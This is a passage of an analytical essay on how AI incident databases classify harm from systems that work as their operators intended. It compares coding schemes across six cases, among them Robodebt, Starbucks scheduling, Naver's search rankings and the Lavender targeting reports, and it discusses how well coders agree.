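This field alone cannot isolate working systems, because "within_purpose" includes harm from errors, bias and design. A planner that cut the bus route because of a bug would get the same value as the one that worked. But coders also record the first "layer" at which the harm arose. "Capability" means the system's own errors, biased outputs and failures to perform. "Human_interaction" covers places where people use or meet the system, and "systemic" covers wider structures such as labour markets and institutions. A researcher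 could get a fairly good list of harmful systems that worked by searching for incidents within purpose but outside the capability layer. She would have to remove some cases by hand, such as those where people relied too heavily on a chatbot, and the list would not show whether the landlord knew about the cold.

### Willful indifference

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) is a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. Its fourth type, "willful indifference", covers harm from AI whose creators are "unconcerned about its moral consequences". This comes closer than any of CSET's categories to describing harm that a company accepts, because an indifferent company can know about the harm without wanting it.

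Critch and Russell illustrate the type with a story about a fictional company, X-corp, that harms its users through A/B testing, which means trying out different versions of a product on different users. An employee brings in an outside non-profit to audit the ethics of X-corp's use of AI, but the auditors find no fault, and the company keeps expanding and harming people.

They conclude that society needs more than methods for building safe and beneficial AI, and they suggest ways AI could help people regulate AI. One proposal is to make systems' decisions interpretable, so that staff and outsiders can understand them and creators have fewer chances to "look the other way". In the case of the landlord with the simulation, this would work better than another private assessment, because the tenants could see what he had seen.

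Incident coders would have to adapt the "willful indifference" type before using it, because Critch and Russell write about the creators of a technology, and the landlord only bought his. They also say that indifference makes the other harms in their taxonomy more likely, which suggests using it as an extra label alongside the one for the mechanism. A coder could enter "integration harm" for all the landlords who were saving fuel and add "willful indifference" for the one whose simulation became public. This would fix some of the problems that Hoffmann's default rule causes.

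Even with a separate category, coders would have trouble finding evidence of this kind of harm. X-corp's auditors missed it, though they presumably saw more of the company than a coder working from news articles would.

No incident database appears to have adopted TASRA. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AIID hosts CSET's harm taxonomy, GMF and the MIT taxonomies. The OECD's reporting form has no equivalent of TASRA's willful indifference. One likely reason is that Critch and Russell were writing about harm on the scale of a society, while most database records concern a particular person or group.

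### Labels for lawful conduct

The council might reasonably object to having its bus plan classified as "willful indifference", or placed in any category with fraudsters. It acted lawfully, and a special label looks like a verdict on its priorities from people nobody elected. The objection is stronger in the AIID because a coder who picks a value from a list can't add "allegedly", as an editor who follows Atherton and McGregor can in a title.

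Even the milder term "integration harm" involves a judgment. Hoffmann defines it as harm from systems used in "inappropriate contexts". Read strictly, this would require a coder to decide that the council should not have used the planner, or should have used it differently, before she could apply the term.

Writing for CSET, Hoffmann puts AI systems for military targeting under harm by design, the same category as apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. But she also says that armed forces may appropriately use targeting systems against lawful combatants if they follow the law of armed conflict. The category therefore covers systems built to harm, whether or not building them was justified.

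Hoffmann treats whether society accepts the harm as a separate question, which affects the choice of remedy. If the harm is unacceptable, governments can ban the use. If it is acceptable or necessary, the aim is to limit it to what is needed, under clear rules that people can contest. The organisation should assign responsibility for decisions in advance, and an independent body should be able to investigate suspected violations. A coder could likewise record that the council's planner worked and that a patient fell ill, and leave the residents to argue about whether the savings were worth it.

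This answers the claim that a category must imply blame, but is harder to apply to buses than to weapons. Nobody disputes that a missile is meant to hurt people, and the law of armed conflict gives an outside standard for when that is permissible. Cuts to bus services have no comparable standard, and Hoffmann does not explain who should decide which harms are socially acceptable. A database could avoid some of the difficulty by dropping the word "inappropriate" and defining the category as cases where the system did what its operator wanted and other people were harmed.

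Leaving the category out would not spare the council a judgment either, because a coder would then have to choose between misuse and failure.

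## Six deployments coded under each scheme

Real deployments are harder to code than the landlord and council examples because operators dispute what they knew and their systems often cause several kinds of harm at once. Four of the six deployments lie in or near the gap between failure and misuse: Naver's search rankings, Starbucks's shift schedules, Australia's Robodebt scheme, and the Israeli military's reported use of a targeting system called Lavender. The other two are controls that should be easier to code: internet users cloned celebrities' voices to make them say racist things, and a faulty algorithm in Arkansas cut disabled people's home care.

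### Naver's search rankings

Naver runs a South Korean internet portal where people search for products and videos. In October 2020 the country's competition regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, fined it 26.7 billion won, or about $23 million. Nam (2020), in *Naver fined W26.7 bil. for manipulating search algorithm*, reported that the regulator found Naver had manipulated its search algorithms to put its own services at the top. The regulator said this had damaged competition in both markets and misled customers into believing the results were "fair and objective".

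Naver denied favouring itself. In a news report on the AI Incident Database, it said it had changed its algorithms about 50 times between 2010 and 2017 to improve search quality, and that the regulator was relying on a select few of those changes. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Responds to Fair Trade Commission Fine* reports that Naver also denied excluding other companies and said it would contest the fine in court. The fine is therefore better evidence of how the rankings changed than of why Naver changed them. If the regulator was right, though, Naver must have known how the changes affected its rivals, because the scheme worked by moving them down the page.

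Harm to customers is harder to measure. The regulator later studied rankings on online shopping platforms, and the OECD's *Platform Algorithm Manipulation Distorts Consumer Choices in South Korea* (2026) gives a machine-written summary of the results. More than 94% of users bought from the first page, and placing more expensive products favoured by the platform at the top raised those products' purchase rate by 34%. These figures show how a rigged ranking can cost customers money, but they don't show how much Naver's ranking cost its customers.

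### Starbucks's shift schedules

The software company Kronos supplied a tool that allocated shifts according to how busy a store was likely to be. In a test copy of the AI Incident Database, a CSET coder wrote that store managers wanted better scheduling and lower labour costs, and that Starbucks would neither confirm nor deny using the software. Baristas' schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. In 2014 *The New York Times* described how one barista, a 22-year-old single mother in San Diego, struggled to plan a month around her shifts.

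The reports don't establish whether Starbucks foresaw any of this when it introduced the tool, but it knew afterwards. In 2015 an advocacy group surveyed its workers and found that the company was not keeping its commitment to predictable schedules, and an executive urged managers in an internal memo to "go the extra mile". The Seattle Times' *Starbucks says its scheduling practices have improved* (2016) reported the company's own assessment. The hardship may therefore have begun as an unforeseen effect and become one that Starbucks accepted, without any change to the software. New York's attorney general wrote to 13 retail chains about scheduling in 2015, but none of the headlines on the AI Incident Database record concerns a lawsuit against Starbucks.

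### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. According to Clarke, Michael and Abbas's *Robodebt* (2023), its purpose was to save labour costs and recover more money. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. Centrelink, the welfare agency, raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had declared to it and the person did not answer a request for more information (Monash Lens, *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*, 2023).

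Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits until the end of June. She truthfully declares no income for those 13 fortnights. The software spreads her earnings evenly over all 26 fortnights of the tax year, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have failed to declare A$13,000 while on benefits.

The Australian government wrongly recovered A$751 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) recounts that the Federal Court declared debt notices under the scheme invalid in 2019. Headlines on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 57* report that the government admitted the scheme was unlawful and that a court approved a settlement of A$1.8 billion.

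Much more is known about this operator than about the others because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated it. In its July 2023 report, the commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way might not comply with the law. It also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, and that the government should then have dropped the scheme or changed it drastically.

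Officials also had public warnings. Figures for the nine months to March 2017 showed that Centrelink had cut 7,456 debts to zero and reduced another 12,524. A Senate inquiry called for the scheme's suspension, but the government rejected its findings. From then on, the false debts were an accepted harm, because officials foresaw them or plainly could have.

Scholars disagree about whether anyone wanted more than the money. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, call the process "malign" and write that it "was meant either directly or collaterally to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients". The phrase "directly or collaterally" leaves open whether the harm was an aim or a side effect, a distinction several of the schemes depend on. An account from the Australian National University instead blames inadequate software and senior managers who could not act once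 its defects were obvious.

### Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that the Israel Defense Forces had used an AI system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza as targets. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) describes a database that at one stage held 37,000 potential targets with apparent links to Hamas. The article's intelligence sources claimed that military officials had permitted strikes that would kill large numbers of Palestinian civilians. Officers also said they spent only seconds verifying each target, mostly by confirming that the target was a man. Fortune (2024) notes that all of these sources are anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts.

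The IDF rejects this description. It told *The Guardian* that it strikes only military targets and operatives, follows the rules on proportionality and investigates exceptional incidents. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes part of the statement, in which the IDF calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack.

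The AI Incident Database's record has changed as the dispute has developed. An early version, with two reports, described a system that "seems to have led to significant errors and mass casualties". The later version, *Incident 672*, has nine reports, including the IDF's statement, and describes the process's degree of automation and accuracy as still disputed. All nine reports are press articles or the IDF's own words, so the record contains no court ruling or official inquiry that could settle what the operator knew.

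### The two controls

In January 2023, users of the message board 4chan made abusive clips with a voice-cloning tool from ElevenLabs, a start-up. The Times' *Emma Watson reads Mein Kampf on 4Chan in deepfake audio trick* (2023) describes the clip in its title and another in which a fake David Attenborough, the broadcaster, makes racist remarks. Vice found that users also appeared to have cloned the voices of the podcaster Joe Rogan and the commentator Ben Shapiro. The tool did what these users wanted, but ElevenLabs objected. The company, which had just released a test version, said that most people used it well but that misuse was growing, and it introduced safeguards.

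The Arkansas case involves a programme that pays carers to visit disabled people at home. Before 2016, a nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of care to provide. The state then adopted an algorithm to improve efficiency. A nurse still visited and asked 286 questions, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but the algorithm sorted people into levels of need, each with a standard number of hours.

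Many people lost hours even though their health had not changed. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and its lawyers discovered during the case that the vendor had inadvertently left out important health problems (The Markup, 2020). Hoffmann names diabetes and cerebral palsy, and says the errors led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the vendor had noticed the errors before the lawsuit. The recipients won, and the state stopped using the system after 2018.

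### The codes side by side

A language model assigned the MIT codes in the table, which come from the AI Incident Database's records. The CSET mechanisms are Hoffmann's, although she cites the Lavender record only in a note to her passage on military systems. The GMF tag for Starbucks comes from the test copy of its record. The records for Naver, Robodebt and Arkansas list GMF among the schemes applied but show no failure tags.

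An asterisk marks a code that has no published source and comes from applying the scheme's definitions to the facts above. For the OECD, the table gives the option under criterion 3 (how the system relates to the incident), then whether a reporter would tick criterion 13 (unintended or wrongful use). The asterisked codes for Naver assume the regulator was right.

| Case | AIID lens | OECD criteria 3 and 13 | MIT entity and intent | GMF failure | CSET mechanism |
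|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Misuse* | Legal non-compliance; ticked* | Human, intentional | Blank* | Harm by design |
| Starbucks | No clear fit* | Contributing factor; not ticked* | AI, intentional | Underspecification | Integration harm |
| Robodebt | Failure* | Direct cause and legal non-compliance; ticked* | AI, unintentional (earlier: human, intentional) | Misconfigured aggregation* | None, because it is not AI* |
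| Lavender | Misuse* | Contributing factor; not ticked* | AI, intentional | Blank* | Harm by design |
| ElevenLabs | Misuse* | Intentional misuse; ticked* | Human, intentional | Unsafe exposure or access* | AI misuse |
| Arkansas | Failure* | Direct cause; not ticked* | AI, unintentional | Coding error* | AI failure |

The results for the controls are mostly as expected. Every scheme except GMF attributes the ElevenLabs clips to people who meant harm. GMF codes for a technical cause, and one of its most common tags, "Unsafe Exposure or Access", seems by its name to fit a voice-cloning tool that anyone could try. Unlike "misuse", which focuses on the people on 4chan, that tag draws attention to what ElevenLabs could have done.

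Even so, surprisingly, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 508* places the clips in the MIT domain for exposure to toxic content, not the one for malicious actors and misuse. This undermines what looked like a way to find working systems with the MIT codes, which was to select intentional, human-caused incidents and exclude the malicious-actor domain. Among these six cases, that search returns Naver but also ElevenLabs, a case of plain misuse, and it misses Starbucks and Robodebt. Six hand-picked cases can't establish an error rate, but here the search fails to separate working systems from misuse.

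### Naver as its own developer

MIT and CSET both classify Naver's harm as intentional, but it counts as "misuse" under the AIID's lens and "harm by design" under Hoffmann's scheme. Hoffmann defines misuse as use against the developer's intentions, which excludes Naver because it built its own search engine. The AIID's lens applies regardless of who built the system. A count of misuse would therefore include Naver under the AIID's lens but not under Hoffmann's scheme.

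The OECD form's option for legal non-compliance fits the regulator's case almost exactly. The OECD's monitor has already treated a similar case as an incident, in *Coupang Fined for Algorithm Manipulation in South Korea* (2024). The shopping company Coupang disputed its penalty, but the monitor's explanation cited the official ruling and fine as confirmation that harm had occurred.

If Naver's version is true, most of these codes change. Naver would have improved its search results and pushed some rivals down as a result, which is integration harm at most, and neither legal non-compliance nor misuse would apply. The MIT code might still be "intentional", because Naver could have expected the rivals to lose traffic even if that wasn't its aim.

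The schemes also differ on who was harmed in *Incident 191*. The AI Incident Database lists only Naver's customers, whereas Hoffmann describes economic harm to competitors. Harm to customers who bought a worse product looks more like a side effect than a means to an end, so a coder who followed the database's record would have a weaker case for harm by design.

### Why Starbucks is both intentional and unintentional

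The three codes differ most clearly for Starbucks, although they concern the same tool and the same hardship. The MIT code is "intentional", Hoffmann puts the case in the unintentional half of her scheme, and the code under CSET's first scheme is "unclear".

The codes differ mostly because the MIT definition of intent covers expected outcomes, and unstable shifts are an expected result of matching staff closely to changing demand. The model also coded the AI as the cause in the entity field, so a coder can consider what the software's goal would predictably produce without deciding what anybody at Starbucks thought. Hoffmann instead asks whether the company was aiming at the hardship. Both answers are reasonable, but a reader who saw only "intentional" and "unintentional" would think the coders disagreed about the facts.

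GMF's "Underspecification" tag also means that something was missing from the specification. From a barista's point of view, it lacked a requirement for stable hours. But if managers wanted the cheapest schedule that covered the shop, the specification matched their wishes, and calling it underspecified presents a conflict of interest as an engineering oversight. The coder still marked the tag as "known" rather than "potential".

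The AIID's lenses don't fit the case well. A barista could reasonably expect more notice of her shifts, so "failure" could apply on the same grounds as for the cold tenant. "Misuse" would require evidence that managers used the tool to cause or facilitate harm, which the reports don't contain.

### What Robodebt was meant to do

Whether Robodebt failed depends on how one defines the software's purpose. It worked if it was meant to average annual income and compare the result with what people had declared, but if it was meant to find people who had been overpaid, it failed in hundreds of thousands of cases. The government preferred the first definition for some time. One 2017 report in the incident record describes ministers changing the debt recovery programme while insisting that it was working.

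The OECD's "direct cause" fits because the debts were erroneous outputs, and legal non-compliance fits because the scheme was unlawful. A reporter can tick both. Judging by its name, GMF's "Misconfigured Aggregation" also seems to fit, since the central mistake was spreading annual income across fortnights. But that mistake was in the policy as well as the code, and engineers could not have corrected it without the government's agreement.

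CSET's scheme excludes Robodebt because, as its coders noted, it was probably a rules-based system with no machine learning and so did not meet CSET's definition of AI. Any count of AI harm that follows this definition therefore omits the best-documented example among the six of harm that an operator accepted. If the scheme did cover Robodebt, Hoffmann's presumption in the operator's favour would be hard to apply, because the Royal Commission established what officials knew. Coders would still have to decide whether to classify the case as integration harm or harm by design.

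A November 2025 copy of the MIT code for *Incident 57* lists the cause as human and the intent as intentional, but a July 2026 copy lists them as AI and unintentional. Both copies list 39 reports, so new reporting probably does not explain the reversal. The definition allows either answer, since officials expected debts but perhaps not false ones, and a slight revision to the model or its instructions could have changed the result. Both copies give the subdomain as lack of capability or robustness, so the earlier one combined a deliberate human act with a category for technical weakness.

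Such a reversal may be unusual. Naver's subdomain also changed between copies of *Incident 191*, from power centralisation to competitive dynamics, but its entity and intent codes stayed the same. The codes for Starbucks did not change in a later copy of *Incident 10*. MIT warns that some of the model's classifications will not match expert consensus and advises users to treat patterns in the data as indicative. The model could have coded Robodebt as "other", but it seldom uses that code. One tally on the AI Incident Database lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as "other".

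Human coders make mistakes too. Under CSET's first scheme, they recorded that the public sector was not using Robodebt, although an Australian government department ran it.

### Which harm the Lavender codes describe

According to the press account, people died in Gaza for at least three different reasons. Some were militants whom the military meant to kill, and others were civilians whose deaths officers foresaw and accepted. Others may have died because of a system failure, in which Lavender wrongly linked them to Hamas. The record has only one MIT code for all these deaths.

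"Intentional" fits the harm to militants and, under the MIT definition, the harm to civilians whose deaths officers expected. It does not fit the harm to people the system misidentified. Hoffmann's scheme could handle this difference better because it allows several mechanisms per incident. But her note cites the record only as an example of a system capable of causing harm, so it doesn't code the harm to misidentified people either. "Failure of human oversight" could cover that harm if officers did approve targets in seconds.

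The entity field is a separate problem because the MIT code lists AI as the main cause. The IDF describes a database that helps analysts, and even in the press account, officers approve targets. "Contributing factor" under the OECD's criterion 3 fits both accounts better because it allows for a supporting role. However, the machine-written summary in *Israel's AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza Leads to Mass Civilian Casualties* (2024), from the OECD's own monitor, gives the software a larger role. It describes an "AI-driven process" with minimal human oversight, which the IDF denies.

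Read literally, the AIID's definition of misuse covers any weapon, because an army that uses AI to choose targets is intentionally using it to facilitate harm, and the definition has no exception for lawful force. MIT's domain for the record, malicious actors and misuse, has the same effect. Hoffmann's "harm by design" leaves the legality of an attack as a separate question. A coder who thinks the strikes lawful and one who thinks them criminal could both accept her label, but probably not MIT's.

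Leaving a GMF field blank is safer than guessing, because the reports allege errors without establishing their technical cause. Harm here may not even require an error. According to a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute, facial recognition software, which may supply data to Lavender, can match a face to a name but cannot judge whether that person is a civilian protected from direct attack. The software could therefore identify everyone correctly and still contribute to an unlawful strike.

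### The Arkansas cuts that were not miscalculated

The published codes for Arkansas agree that the AI failed. The AI Incident Database lists *Incident 110* under AI, unintentional and lack of capability, and Hoffmann codes the case as AI failure. These codes are justified for the people whose diabetes or cerebral palsy the software mishandled, but other people also lost care.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence* says the programme negatively affected nearly half of recipients. If that figure and Hoffmann's 19% refer to the same group, then more than a quarter of all recipients lost out even though the known miscalculations had not affected them, and these people were the majority of those harmed. This estimate is rough. The University of Michigan's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports that state officials said a substantial percentage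 of people had gained hours, and that recipients replied that the state could not produce data on the changes in either direction.

Some of the remaining cuts were not deliberate policy. In one case, the algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", which is a design flaw even if the software added up his answers correctly. The AI Incident Database description also mentions outputs that varied wildly after small changes in the inputs. But somebody chose the number of hours for each level of need, and a person whom the software placed in the right level could still lose care because that number was low, even if the code for diabetes had been corrected.

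Coding the case as a "failure" largely hides the cuts that the algorithm calculated correctly. The MIT taxonomy allows only one value for intent, so the unintended errors determine the code even for people whose cuts were calculated correctly. Hoffmann's scheme allows integration harm to be recorded alongside AI failure, but she records only the failure. The OECD form lets a reporter tick "contributing factor" or "other" as well as "direct cause", but only someone who already suspected that the correct calculations had also done harm would think to do so. A second entry in the AI Incident Database covers home-care algorithms in several states, including Arkansas, but doesn't separate the miscalculated cuts from the rest.

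The errors seem to have been only part of the problem. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had defeated the algorithm, says that Arkansas replaced it with a simpler system that found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care immediately, before they could appeal. The advocates say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. They objected to the eligibility decisions and the denial of hearings, which repairing the old software would not have addressed.

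## Whether intent can be read from public reports

People who hold the four views disagree first about whether an outsider can tell what an operator wanted or expected. If published reports reveal this, two people who read the same reports should usually enter the same value.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two coders would get by luck. Suppose that two coders each read the same 20 incidents and enter these values:

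| | Coder B: intentional | Coder B: unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: intentional | 9 | 1 |
| Coder A: unintentional | 3 | 7 |

They agree on 16 incidents, or 80%. Coder A entered "intentional" for 50% of the incidents and Coder B for 60%. If they had picked values at random in those proportions, both would have entered "intentional" 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6) and both "unintentional" 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4). Chance alone would therefore produce 50% agreement, and kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

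κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On a common scale, 0.60 is at the top of "moderate". But with only 20 incidents, a rough 95% interval for this kappa is wide, from 0.25 to 0.95. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) explains that if an interval includes zero, the data cannot rule out chance-level agreement.

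Percent agreement is especially misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose two coders review 20 incidents and answer CSETv1's question about whether somebody developed or deployed the system to do harm. Each enters "yes" once, but for different incidents. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%, without agreeing on any case of intended harm. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

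### The published figures

CSET's work could in principle be used to calculate a kappa for annotators' agreement on intent. According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators classified each CSETv1 incident independently before peer review, and the site has separate pages for individual annotators. But those pages, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, define the fields without showing which values the annotator chose, so a kappa can't be calculated from them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports only that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience to a case.

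In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents from the raw reports, then resolved their differences to reach a consensus. Eight language models classified the same incidents. On the causal taxonomy, which includes intent, every model matched the consensus more often than the two reviewers had initially matched each other.

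The causal score is weaker evidence about intent than it seems, because it pools 30 ratings, ten each for entity, intent and timing, with no separate figure for intent. Timing is easy to code, since nearly all the tracker's incidents occurred after deployment. Two coders who agreed on all ten timings but only seven entities and seven intents would still score 80%.

The human baseline was also easy to beat, because it measured how often the two reviewers agreed with each other, while the model was scored against their consensus. Suppose the reviewers disagreed about intent in four of the ten incidents, and each reviewer's answer became the consensus in two of those. Each reviewer would match the consensus in eight incidents but the other reviewer in only six. A model that matched the consensus in seven would beat the baseline of six but do worse than either reviewer.

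The expert reviewers also differed in their other ratings. The MIT AI Risk Repository measured their agreement on these with a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. It was 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act and 0.31 for the severity of harm. The repository attributes the disagreements partly to incomplete reports and partly to taxonomies that require judgment.

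Zhang and colleagues reported that, for RiskNet, the model and the experts agreed on intent alone in 78% of cases. Intent had only two possible values, so a guess would often be right. Kappa corrects for such chance agreement. If the model and the experts used the labels in the same proportions, 78% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56 if half the test cases were intentional, and about 0.31 if only a fifth were.

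Average agreement can also hide disagreement about the difficult cases. A voice-cloning fraudster's intent to take money is clear without access to his emails. The MIT AI Risk Repository listed 329 cases of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation among 426 malicious-actor incidents on an older page of its tracker. Coders could agree on nearly all of those cases, and on most breakdowns, but still disagree about every difficult case involving a landlord.

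### What a reporter can find out

Coders can also agree and be wrong. MIT told its reviewers to use only the reports, so their agreement shows how consistently people read the reports, not whether the reports were accurate. If every newspaper repeated the landlord's statement that the cold had surprised him, every coder might enter "unintentional" even if he had already received the simulation that predicted it.

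*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* distinguishes facts that are unavailable from facts that are unattainable. The simulation exists but is unavailable, because the landlord will not hand it over. The wording of the installer's warning would be unattainable if he gave it by telephone and neither man remembers it. The AIID's editors give the example of unattainable facts in system logs that recorded too little or were destroyed. They therefore expect some information to be missing even where the law requires companies to report.

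Design documents might show what an operator wanted from a system, but reporters rarely see them. Official investigators can learn more. Hoffmann cites the US road safety regulator, which found many crashes in which a car's automated driving system had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact, though a roadside witness would have seen only a driver who failed to brake.

Outsiders often cannot tell which AI model was used, so a reporter who finds a fake sexual image may not know whether the model's developer shared the user's aim.

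Often the only remaining evidence of intent is the operator's own account. Naver and the Israeli military may have described their systems truthfully, but both had an obvious interest in being believed. Accusers have interests too, since a rival or a plaintiff may gain if the harm looks deliberate.

Operators may also answer a narrower question than the coder's. A landlord who says he never wanted anyone to be cold has denied intending the cold as a goal but not expecting it, and the MIT definition depends on whether he expected it.

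### Evidence that arrives later

Evidence about intent can emerge long after a coder has classified an incident. In early 2017, a coder who relied on ministers' statements could reasonably have recorded Robodebt's false debts as unintentional. The Royal Commission's 2023 findings would support coding them as harm that officials foresaw.

Whether anyone changes the code depends on who maintains it. CSET stopped coding in 2024, so its codes will probably stay as they are unless somebody else takes over. The MIT AI Risk Repository plans to reclassify all of the AIID's reports with an updated choice of model and revised instructions. The new codes should reflect any reports that editors have added since the last classification, but reclassifying could also change the codes of incidents about which nothing new has been reported.

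Even the same model can rate an incident differently from one run to the next. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, the most consistent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeated its ratings 94% of the time on average, and the least consistent, Claude Haiku 4.5, 69%. When an old code changes, readers therefore need to know whether an inquiry or a software update caused it.

GMF handles revision better, because its "known" and "potential" labels let later editors upgrade or downgrade a tag as the evidence improves. Sidhu and colleagues propose something similar for official reporting, with dated initial, follow-up and final reports that share an ID. Both methods depend on somebody returning to the case. A regulator can require a company to file a final report, but nobody is required to file one with the AIID about a landlord.

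### Asking about cause

Reporting forms differ in how much causal information they require at the start. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission first asks "What went wrong with the system?" and what the likely cause is. It leaves the definitive root cause to the final report. The OECD and CSET try to capture causes in detailed categories from the outset. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. The Commission's question is also worded for faults, so a landlord whose system worked as intended could truthfully answer "nothing".

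In their own template, Sidhu and colleagues tell reporters to describe what the system observably did and to "Avoid causal explanations". Reporters list suspected causes in a later section, where the options include problems with the data or model, organisational context, and gaps in governance or policy. They also record the system's intended and actual use, but the template has no field for whether anyone intended the harm.

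A reporter could describe the bus plan on this form without claiming that anything had malfunctioned. Comparing intended and actual use could also reveal that a landlord had installed office software in flats. It might not reveal that a landlord wants his tenants out, because a reporter could enter "heating control" as both the intended and the actual use. However, Sidhu and colleagues define an incident's end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning, which implies a breakdown, and the council's planner was functioning normally all along.

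### Finer grades of intent

Some reports contain evidence of intent, which a coder may want to record. Hoffmann suggests that future work could use "a more disaggregated representation of intentionality" but does not specify the grades. The Model Penal Code's four mental states would be a natural starting point, with extra values for unforeseeable harm and missing evidence. A coder could then distinguish the landlord who read the simulation from the one who never thought about the top floor.

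Finer grades of intent require more evidence about the operator's state of mind, and each added grade gives coders another boundary to disagree about. A weighted kappa would count a disagreement between "knowing" and "reckless" as minor, but one of the coders would still be wrong.

One possible solution is to record the lowest grade that the published evidence supports. When the landlord's story first appears, the coder enters "not established". If the installer then tells a reporter about his warning, the code becomes "at least reckless", and if the simulation comes out in court, it becomes "at least knowing". An email about getting rid of the tenants would raise it to "purposeful". The coder would lower it again if the warning turned out to concern a different building.

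This would distinguish a lack of intent from a lack of evidence, which Hoffmann's default to "unintentional" does not. It would still treat operators unequally, because a landlord whose tenants can afford a lawyer is more likely to have his emails read out in court and therefore to receive a high grade.

### Four facts instead of a motive

Another approach is to leave out mental states and code what happened. The following questions are also a suggestion, not part of a published scheme:

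1. Did the system do what its operator had set it up to do?
2. Had anyone warned the operator about this kind of harm, and when?
3. Did the operator continue after the warning without ending the harm?
4. Did the operator gain, and would it have gained as much if nobody had suffered?

Coders could mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, borrowing the labels that Sidhu and colleagues use for dates and quantities.

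There is some evidence that people agree more readily about facts like these. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that two raters sorted 30 difficult cases into seven causes and agreed on 29 (kappa 0.957), and attributes this to categories based on concrete, observable behaviour. But the raters could see the task, the correct outcome and a record of what the agent had done, while an incident coder often has only a few news articles.

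*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses incidents reported in the news. Two researchers checked a language model's judgments about which work tasks were exposed to AI in 100 incidents, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89. They may have agreed more because they both started from the model's answers.

People can disagree even on factual questions. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), raters decided whether incidents matched a topic. For injuries involving self-driving vehicles, agreement between two raters, measured by kappa, averaged only 0.56, although the study had very few pairs of raters.

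The Starbucks scheduling tool is a useful test of the four questions, because the MIT and CSET codes for it conflict.

| Question | Answer for Starbucks | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system work as set up? | Yes, it appears to have matched shifts to predicted store traffic | Estimated |
| Had anyone warned the operator? | Yes, publicly, by 2014, when *The New York Times* described a barista's schedule | Known |
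| Did the harm continue? | Yes, according to a workers' survey in 2015; Starbucks reported improvements in 2016 | Estimated |
| Did the operator gain? | Probably, through lower labour costs, and it would have saved as much if staff had not minded | Estimated |

The answers change over time in a way that a single intent code would not record. Before the newspaper article, the coder can establish that the system worked, but not that Starbucks had been warned. After it, she can record that the company knew of the hardship while some of its staff still reported unpredictable schedules. She does not have to decide whether Starbucks wanted this or was slow to fix it. The company could accept most of the table without admitting to a bad motive, although the first answer depends on other people's accounts of the software.

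The table also shows where coders would need firmer rules. Starbucks did try to improve its scheduling, so one coder might enter "continued" and another "partly fixed". Coders would also have to agree on what counts as a warning, because an operator can receive one without anybody writing to it. Hoffmann describes a testing company that used voice recognition to look for impostors in English tests for UK visas. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, yet staff still classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid. A rule that counted only letters or news articles would exclude the 97% figure, even though it was a clear warning.

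Coders can also make the opposite mistake. If critics predict harm from almost every new system, a coder who counts every general objection will conclude that nearly all operators were warned. Counting only dated warnings about the specific harm would help. Operators would also gain less by deliberately staying ignorant, because a public warning would count even if they hadn't read it.

The question about gain comes closest to motive and is the hardest to answer. It relies on Bentham's distinction between means and side effects, which also separates Naver's case from Starbucks's. To answer it, a coder has to imagine what would have happened without the harm, and the AIID's editors think it is sometimes impossible to determine that kind of counterfactual.

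With the landlords, the question can fail to help a coder determine intent at all. If a tenant on an old, cheap lease leaves because her flat is cold, her landlord can charge the next tenant more, whether he wanted her out or only wanted to save fuel. The system, the warning and the gain may be the same in both buildings. A coder could tell the two landlords apart only with evidence like the email about getting rid of the tenants.

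## What is missed or miscounted

Coders can classify only the cases that reach a database, even if they know what every operator intended. Whether a separate category for systems that work as intended would change anyone's conclusions therefore depends on whether such cases go missing before they reach a database or during coding.

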